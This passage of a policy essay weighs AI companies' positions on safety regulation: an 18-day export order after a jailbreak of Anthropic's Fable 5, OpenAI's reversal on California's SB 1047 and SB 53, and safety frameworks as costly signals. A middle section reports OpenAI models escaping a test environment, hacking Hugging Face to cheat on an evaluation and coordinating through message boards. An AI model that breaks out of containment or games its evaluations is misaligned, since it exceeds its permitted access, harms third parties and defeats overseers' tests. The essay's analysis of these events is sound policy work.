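The danger is that the baseline rises. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. That is reasonable for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair, but less reassuring for general hacking ability. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because the other model is already available.

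The scales would also rate UK AISI's jailbreak differently. In about two days, it progressed from single answers to several steps of a malicious task, which would raise its depth rating on the CNAS scale. Anthropic's scale would reflect that progress only if the change gave attackers more capability or made their work easier.

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before rating it. Anthropic's comparison covered the testing on other companies' models. Testing variants would have addressed Moussouris's doubts about the fix and the officials' fear that someone could develop the technique further.

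### Hazard, proportion and procedure

Anthropic was right about the hazard Amazon had demonstrated. The flaws were simple, and weaker models could find and exploit them. Attackers could also have used the technique, as Kahn notes, but they could have used the weaker models just as well. The officials were right that a serious failure of the safeguards would matter more for Fable 5 than for any other public model, and UK AISI's results gave them real reason for concern. But Amazon's report was weak evidence that such a failure had happened.

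Whether the order was proportionate depends on how long it lasted. Suppose, with invented figures, that on June 12 there was a 2% chance that attackers could extend the technique to everything Mythos 5 can do, and that this would do 1,000 units of harm a week. The expected harm is then 20 units a week. If the shutdown itself does 15 units of harm a week, a short pause prevents more harm than it causes. Once tests have lowered the estimated chance to 0.2%, the expected harm falls to 2 units a week, and each further week of the shutdown does more harm than it prevents.

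The shutdown lasted 18 days. Anthropic did not say when CAISI finished its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time the government needed.

The order was also broader than the problem. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique gave little or nothing new to Mythos 5's users, who already had fewer safeguards, but the order cut off their access too. The FDA similarly responded to the gene-therapy death of 1999 by stopping even experiments that did not use the suspect virus. Officials could defend the order by saying they had lost confidence in Anthropic as a whole. Still, they restored some access to Mythos 5 four days before they restored Fable 5, which suggests that they came to see the difference between the two models.

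Anthropic could have made the order unnecessary by voluntarily pausing Fable 5 for a few days. The officials' complaint about its attitude looks stronger in hindsight, because the company managed to block the technique once it had to. It could not have trained and tested a new classifier in the 90 minutes it says it had, but it could have switched the model off. The company would have lost some revenue and perhaps invited similar demands in future.

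The procedure was poor even if the officials were right about the risk. Their letter contained no specifics, and they had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify restrictions. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions require clear rules and a transparent process. He also pointed to the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic. Warner is a Democrat and belongs to the opposing party, but CNAS also criticized the lack of an established process, and the official's remark about Moussouris's politics lends some support to Warner's suspicion about the administration's motives.

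The end of the controls doesn't show who was right. Lutnick said he was withdrawing them after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The new classifier may have reduced a serious risk, or the evaluation may have found that the risk was small from the start. Lutnick's wording fits both explanations. CAISI could help outsiders choose between them by publishing its results for the old safeguards.

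## OpenAI and California's AI safety laws

OpenAI's dispute with California went on for two years and concerned laws for every leading AI developer, whereas the Fable 5 order affected only one company's models and lasted 18 days. OpenAI opposed a strict bill in 2024, tried to soften its successor in 2025, and asked the state to make the resulting law tougher in 2026.

### Two bills from one senator

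Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The first, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. It addressed "critical harms", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) reported that Newsom was concerned about which models the bill covered. That was not OpenAI's main objection.

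Exactly a year later, Newsom signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million that have trained a model above the same computing threshold. They must publish a safety framework with their own rules for handling catastrophic risks. They choose most of what goes into the framework, but the state can fine them for breaking it.

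| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Must describe the company's approach to listed topics |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down promptly | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
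| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the largest fine for a first violation would have been $20 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53.

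### What OpenAI objected to

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). A year later, the company's head of global affairs sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane did not name SB 53, but the legislature was considering it at the time.

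| Type of claim | Kwon, 2024 | Lehane, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Supports the goal of safe development | Supports safety testing, but says states can't do the most sensitive kind |
| Cost and innovation | Slower innovation, and engineers and entrepreneurs leaving California | California falling behind, Chinese rivals gaining, small companies needing an exemption |
| States or Congress | The federal government should regulate the most advanced models | California should accept federal or European arrangements in place of its own |

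Neither man argued that the danger was small, so their letters give observers no reason to think it is. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was mostly fair. Kwon objected to state agencies overseeing safety plans, but he did not call any technical requirement mistaken or estimate what any requirement would cost.

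Kwon took his most specific warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, who had written that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Lofgren had some evidence that this could happen, since Meta had withheld a model from the European Union (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). But Kwon didn't say that OpenAI would move or withhold models. OpenAI knew its own plans better than Lofgren did, and observers could have checked a statement about them.

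The argument for federal control had more substance. Federal agencies have experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Kwon warned that states would compete with them for scarce staff. The argument was also convenient for OpenAI. Congress had passed no such rules, so blocking the state bill would leave the company free of them at both levels. Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported, none of which would have forced it to do anything. As he described them, they would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to AI tools and improve AI education.

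Lehane made a more concrete proposal in 2025. California would treat a developer as complying with state law if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with one such agency, CAISI, so it would have qualified through steps it had already taken. The code contained real requirements, but signing it was easier than meeting them. Under a narrower version of the idea in SB 53, the state may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow that standard breaks state law if it fails to meet it.

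When OpenAI (2025) published Lehane's letter, it also warned that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". This warning contains two separate claims, one about the pace of innovation and one about how much the rules would reduce the hazard.

### Anthropic's amendments

A month before Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee that it would support SB 1047 if lawmakers changed it, and listed the changes it wanted clause by clause. These included dropping a planned new regulator, giving companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and removing a rule about pricing. Under its proposal, the state could punish companies only for failing to publish and follow a safety plan or for lying about it, unless a catastrophe was imminent or had already happened.

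These changes would have made things easier for Anthropic, so it had a stake in them. But anyone could compare the list with the bill, and Anthropic gave reasons from its experience applying its own safety rules to two product launches. It found the burden reasonable for a company that could afford to train such models, which undercuts the idea that the basic requirement was ruinous. The first launch also revealed many ambiguities in the rules, which supports Anthropic's argument for leaving the details flexible.

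Lawmakers made some of the changes, dropping the pricing rule and replacing the proposed regulator with a board that had fewer powers, but they kept the 72-hour deadline. On the day Kwon wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic still worried that the attorney general could go to court to stop a company before any harm had occurred.

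Two leading developers of the same kind of product therefore read nearly the same bill and disagreed about whether it was worth having. Anthropic expected to have to comply too, so its view that the burden was feasible is better evidence than Kwon's unquantified warning. But supporting a safety bill also helped Anthropic maintain its reputation for caution.

Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which resembled its earlier requests. The law created no new AI regulator, gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, and focused on publication and honesty. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required it to change little.

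### What happened after SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. No major AI developer appears to have left California or refused to release a model there because of it. Either move would have been big news, so the prediction of an exodus looks wrong for this law. Smaller effects would be much harder to see, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many startups or engineers chose another state, or of what the large developers spend on complying.

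This is only a weak test of Kwon's claim, because he was talking about SB 1047, which never took effect. Its annual audits and ban on some releases might have driven companies away even though a disclosure law did not. The vinyl chloride makers' warnings are hard to test for the same reason, since they were about a stricter draft.

OpenAI had delays and heavy costs in 2026, but not because of SB 53. The company released its GPT-6 Astra model in early September after a delay over cybersecurity concerns, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). It also said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI itself had decided to do that security work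 after its models escaped.

There is little evidence yet on whether SB 53 has made AI safer. The state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and it will be anonymous. But the law didn't cover the best-known incident of its first year, which somewhat supports OpenAI's doubt about how much state rules would improve safety.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the models had also worked together through message boards.

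OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. It acknowledged in a technical report that its models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

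SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of the law's definition of a critical incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model, as long as the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". OpenAI, which opposed the bill in 2024, could have argued that stealing test answers did not meet that condition, but the bill might still have required it to report the break-in within three days.

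On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as a model getting past another organization's security in a way that could expose its confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack but leaves out many other things an escaped model might do. OpenAI also wanted stronger rules to keep models from getting around a developer's internal security.

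On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misbehavior and a safety evaluation that a model must pass before release. It also backed four California bills, including one on independent evaluation and one on standards for auditors.

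### Why did OpenAI change its mind?

Part of OpenAI's change in position came before the break-in, so the break-in cannot explain all of it. By May 2026 OpenAI was already promoting similar safety laws in several states, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Lehane called this "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws would serve as a national standard because Congress was deadlocked. OpenAI even endorsed the approach in Illinois, which requires outside audits. This pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company. On July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Lehane (2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

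So the attack can't explain why OpenAI came to support SB 53, though it may explain why the company then wanted more. The earlier shift probably had more to do with Congress. OpenAI had always said it wanted one set of rules, and by 2026 matching state laws were the most likely way to get it. A company might have done the same whether it sincerely preferred federal rules or just wanted to influence laws it could no longer stop. Gizmodo favors the cynical reading, that OpenAI was trying to make the state rules as favorable to itself as possible.

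OpenAI still wants Congress to set the rules, as it did in 2024, but it has given up the idea that states should stay out until then. Its reversal therefore doesn't show that everything it said earlier was wrong. Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that Congress would probably not act in time, and two years later OpenAI was still asking Congress to act. In 2024 an observer could usefully have asked OpenAI what it would support if Congress did nothing. The company has also moved from praising voluntary commitments to requesting binding ones, a bigger change than its constant talk of "federal regulation" might suggest.

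The evidence changed in the summer of 2026. SB 1047 had already addressed the possibility of models acting on their own and controls failing, so the type of danger was not new. But a real attack on another company is much stronger evidence than a hypothetical one, and it should have made a well-meaning developer more worried.

OpenAI's interests changed at the same time. It needed to reassure customers, investors and regulators, and it made its request to California five days before publishing the report on the warning signs it had missed. It had also started paying for better security. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new safeguards cost each developer $100 million a year. A law requiring them would cost OpenAI that much before it adopted them, but almost nothing once it had decided to keep them anyway, while every rival without them would still have to pay $100 million. OpenAI's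 support for the law would then be very weak evidence that the safeguards are worth the money.

Observers could learn more from companies that saw the same evidence but had different interests, as DuPont's customers did over CFCs. For AI, support would be most informative if it came from a developer that had not yet paid for the safeguards and would struggle to afford them. OpenAI's own records would also help, especially any estimates from 2024 and 2025 of what the California bills would cost it. If those estimates were low, its warnings about innovation were not about its own situation.

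Observers can also consider whether a company accepts rules that could seriously hurt it. In October 2026 OpenAI told Newsom that it supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside AI companies, but it did not back court orders to block risky models. Anthropic did, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general could ask a judge to halt a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Because a judge could use this power against Anthropic, the proposal is better evidence of sincerity than a request for more reporting.

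This was a reversal for Anthropic too, which had called such court orders "a vector for overreach" in 2024. The evidence of danger had grown, but Anthropic had also lost Fable 5 to an order that no judge had approved. That loss may have made a system in which officials must first persuade a court more attractive to the company.

### Who gains from a safety law?

Critics often accuse large AI companies of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve an industry, or part of it, instead of the public. A big company can do this by supporting rules that it can afford to follow and its competitors can't. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" against newer companies if lawmakers eventually applied them more widely, though he also said the protections might be necessary. His company specializes in systems for controlling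 AI, so mandatory monitoring might bring it customers. His criticism is somewhat more believable because it goes against that apparent interest.

Many compliance costs, such as a basic monitoring team, don't grow in proportion to a company's size, so they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $20 million a year (an invented figure) would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. OpenAI accepted this point in 2025, when Lehane asked California to exempt small developers from requirements that larger companies were "in a better position to bear".

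The exemptions are also the companies' best answer to the charge. Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 would largely spare smaller companies, and SB 53 exempts companies below the revenue threshold from most of its duties. Neither would have much effect on a startup that trains modest models. The burden would fall hardest on a company just above the threshold, and on startups generally if the state later lowered it. Lawmakers can keep the safeguards and reduce the advantage to large companies by raising the threshold or helping smaller companies with the cost.

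Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a stronger complaint. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risks from copies that other people had altered, including copies with the safeguards removed. A developer can prevent most such changes by keeping the model on its own servers, but not after publishing it. The rule would therefore have favored companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their best models without releasing them for download. It could still be justified, because a model whose safeguards anyone can remove may be more dangerous.

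In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the big American companies were warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because AI systems were also becoming more capable and escaping from tests at the same time. Some people making the accusation also have money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI startups, told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The firm would have had reason to write that whether or not the bill was a disguised gift to large companies.

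OpenAI says it wants to raise safety standards across the industry. In September, Lehane went further, writing that OpenAI would work toward global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Slowing down would be a large sacrifice for OpenAI, and a company interested only in keeping out small rivals would have little reason to offer it. But the offer doesn't bind OpenAI until it accepts a limit that someone else can enforce.

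Observers should therefore be as skeptical of a developer's request for regulation as of its objection to regulation. Kimura's charge is about why OpenAI wants monitoring, so even if true, it doesn't settle whether monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack sooner. Observers can examine that directly by asking whether the monitoring OpenAI now proposes would have flagged the warning signs that the company says appeared weeks beforehand, and whether anyone would have been required to act on them.

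## Company safety frameworks as evidence of good faith

Companies change their positions on safety rules as their interests change, as OpenAI did over California's laws, so it helps to have something they wrote before the dispute. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which state what they will do when their models reach specified levels of danger. If the relevant rule is older than the dispute, observers can compare the company's objection with it, even if they don't understand the technology.

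### Comparing an objection with the company's own rule

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four danger thresholds. A model reaches one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. It also recommends that every developer make a strong case that its safeguards are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably".

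Suppose a government withdraws a model of this kind because testers got weapons advice from it, and Anthropic objects. Some objections would fit Anthropic's policy much better than others.

| Possible objection | What Anthropic has written | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The trick worked once and nobody could repeat it | Safeguards should be hard to get around reliably | Yes |
| The testers were professional chemists | This threshold is about people with basic training, but another covers teams backed by experts | Only if the model is below the other threshold |
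| A rival's model gives the same advice | Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do | Poorly |
| Nobody has been hurt | The threshold depends on what a model could help people do | No |

A company's objection can be correct even if it fits poorly with the company's safety framework, as the one about a rival's model might be. Comparing the two tests whether the company is applying its own standard, which is evidence of good faith but not of the size of the hazard.

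Anthropic's wording leaves the company a lot of discretion. It doesn't define "significantly", and Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold for automated research is the most precise, because a model reaches it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". But Anthropic decides when that has happened, without an outside judge, which DuPont's promise on CFCs also lacked.

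A framework doesn't help observers judge a dispute if it doesn't cover the hazard at issue. None of the four thresholds covers hacking, so observers of the Fable 5 dispute could not use them to judge Anthropic's objection.

### When a costly act separates the sincere from the insincere

Publishing a framework takes almost no money or effort, so observers need some way to tell which companies mean it. The economist Michael Spence explained how observers can make this kind of distinction in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't see how able an applicant is. If they could, they would pay an able worker 2 and a less able one 1. Each unit of education costs an able person 0.5 and a less able person 1, because able people find studying easier.

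Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That education costs an able person 0.75, less than the raise of 1, so they get it. It costs a less able person 1.5, so they don't. Education then reveals ability even if it teaches nothing useful. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, both kinds of people would get the education and employers would learn nothing from it. If they asked for 2.5, neither kind would get it.

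So an act separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if

cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere company

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause in training costs $30 million to a company that would use the time for productive safety work, and $80 million to one that would only lose ground to its rivals. If being believed is worth $50 million to each company, only the first pauses. If it is worth $100 million, both pause, and observers can no longer use the pause to tell them apart, even though it costs each company as much as before.

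Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that responsible conduct also benefits the company. This is a problem for the usual defense of Anthropic's record, which is that it has given up a lot of money for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies then became much more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, the practices spread and everyone is safer, but a company that cares only about recruiting also has reason to adopt them.

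Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They described four kinds:

- Tying hands, which means making a public promise that would be costly to break.
- Sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start and can't get back.
- Installment costs, which the sender keeps paying over time.
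- Reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover later.

One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which gave up an early lead. They thought OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-4 had worked less well as a signal, because the rush that followed ChatGPT overshadowed it. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was criticizing a company she helped to oversee.)

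### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

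The promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to develop the classifiers needed for ASL-3, which the company activated in May 2025. But Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, so the promise was vaguest about the most powerful models, for which a pause was most likely.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise.

| Subject | Earlier versions | February 2026 version |
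|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause | No promise to pause regardless of rivals |
| Rivals | Anthropic reduces its own models' risk whatever others do | Anthropic separates its own plans from what the whole industry should do, and promises to do the latter only if rivals do |
| Standard for powerful models | Safeguards set by level, mostly undefined from ASL-4 up | A "strong argument" that the model is safe |
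| Future safety work | Requirements for training and release | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | An early safeguards report in 2025 | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, called the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "currently not possible".

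These reasons rested on the argument that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the most careless ones set the pace. Whether the pause makes the world more dangerous depends on how the others react. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 4. If the careful one pauses, the total falls from 5 points to 4 if nothing else changes, but rises to 6 if the careless one takes the lead and its share grows from 4 to 6. Anthropic didn't publish an estimate that would let observers judge which case is closer to the truth, and it acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

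The problem of rivals wasn't new either. By its own account, Anthropic recognized in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later levels alone, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. It later learned that they hadn't, and that the tests were harder to interpret than it expected. These are real changes, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its competitors would have given the same reasons. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That flexibility makes the policy weaker evidence of good faith, as loose wording did with DuPont's promise.

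Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. But there is no clear case of Anthropic reaching a point where it had to pause and then carrying on. It withdrew the promise to pause first, which still removed the protection the promise had offered. Anthropic kept the promise while that was easy and dropped it when it expected that to become harder, so observers can't infer much about its sincerity from the years when the promise was in force.

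Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It could have kept the promise and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it never had to pause, and few outsiders would have noticed. It considered this, rejected it, and took a lot of bad publicity instead. This is decent evidence that the company is honest about what its policy requires.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind make exceptions for rivals

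The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

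The announcement is the most useful condition for observers because they could see whether OpenAI had made it, whereas OpenAI would judge the other conditions itself. The condition on overall risk also gets easier to meet as the rival behaves worse, since one more unsafe model adds less to a danger that already exists.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework define "critical capability levels" and corresponding safeguards. The company recommends some of these safeguards to the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. By 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

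The three companies' positions are therefore closer than the criticism of Anthropic in February might suggest. Each has reserved the right to do less if its competitors do less. If all three rely on that exception, each can cite the others as its reason, and none has to be the first to do more. When a company cites a rival's conduct, observers should ask which rival, which model and which missing safeguard it means, because they can check those details but can't check a general reference to competition.

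### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors after it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organizers had the February change in mind, among other things.

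Anthropic did weaken its pledge in February, but it explained why in a public post, so the charge that it did so "quietly" is wrong. "Quietly" better describes an earlier revision. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to stop some insiders from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic keeps a marked-up copy of that version on its website, but it made much less effort to publicize this change than the February one.

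*AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including three Fields Medal winners, several novelists and a co-founder of Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The number of signatures adds little evidence because most signatories had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. Their range of opinion is stronger evidence. Some want AI development to stop and others want it to go as fast as possible, so they were not all following one leader. However, they could have had different grievances, and some work for or invest in Anthropic's competitors.

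The signatories also didn't say what a safe AI company would look like or whether any other developer qualifies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available and still not good enough. On that view, the statement could be entirely true and still not help observers decide whether to trust Anthropic more or less than OpenAI.

In October, Mowshowitz examined two competing lists of what Anthropic had done in the past year. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed evidence against the company, including the February revision, huge purchases of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei responded by listing acts that he said were major sacrifices for Anthropic, such as its strict biological safeguards, its support for SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that people could find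 an ulterior motive for each.

Those acts are not equally good evidence of good faith. Supporting SB 53 committed Anthropic to little it wasn't already doing. The biological safeguards are better evidence, because they block harmless requests from paying customers every day, and few of those customers would have complained if the safeguards were weaker. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made sacrifices but suspects that in several cases it had little choice, for other legitimate reasons.

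### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment.

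Anthropic held back alone by pausing pretraining for six weeks, although no promise required it to and it had said nine months earlier that it couldn't make one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is half of it.

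The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how the six-week delay would affect safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a fifteenth of its length, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Later models lose much less time than this one because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

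The AI Futures Project was more impressed by another step. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The group's forecasting model predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the waiting period would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimated a 37-day delay for superintelligence. But they used the same forecasting model, so their result is not independent confirmation. Anthropic also calls the waiting period an experiment and can end it.

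The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has a reason to find Anthropic's step inadequate. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who also wants AI companies to stop, was harsher about the 14 days, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. Neither criticism shows that Anthropic was insincere. A delay can hurt a company badly and barely affect the danger, which makes it good evidence of good faith even though it is a poor safety measure. The estimate of two to three days also leaves out any good Anthropic does with the time, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

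Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). For a company that had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is more than $100 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei had also proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Still, if investors reward a company for a delay, an insincere company would want to announce one too.

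Outsiders also can't easily verify that there was a delay, because Anthropic had never published the original date. Training runs slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or software faults, and a company could present such a slip as caution. That is less likely here because hundreds of employees would know, and because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so investors could sue if it misled them. The transfer of more than 100 staff is probably a better signal than the delay, because those people stop working on more capable models for as long as the transfer lasts. The signal would be stronger if Anthropic reported in six months how many had gone back.

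### Do AI companies keep voluntary commitments?

One of the most systematic checks is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025). In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting their weights and labeling AI-made content. The researchers divided each commitment into specific actions and credited each company for the ones it had publicly disclosed.

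OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something left out a lot.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets zero, while one that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it can score well. Companies have some reason to keep security details private, since publishing them helps thieves. The researchers also had to decide for themselves what vague commitments required, and a different rubric would have given different scores. OpenAI scored highest, but its models broke into Hugging Face a year later, which shows the limits of what the scores measure.

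The study also covers commitments that were fairly easy to keep, none of which required a company to stop training a model while its rivals went on. If companies can document only about half of what they promised in these cases, observers shouldn't expect more from promises that would make them lose their lead. Anthropic's February revision is a single case, but it supports the same conclusion.

### Revisions before and during a dispute

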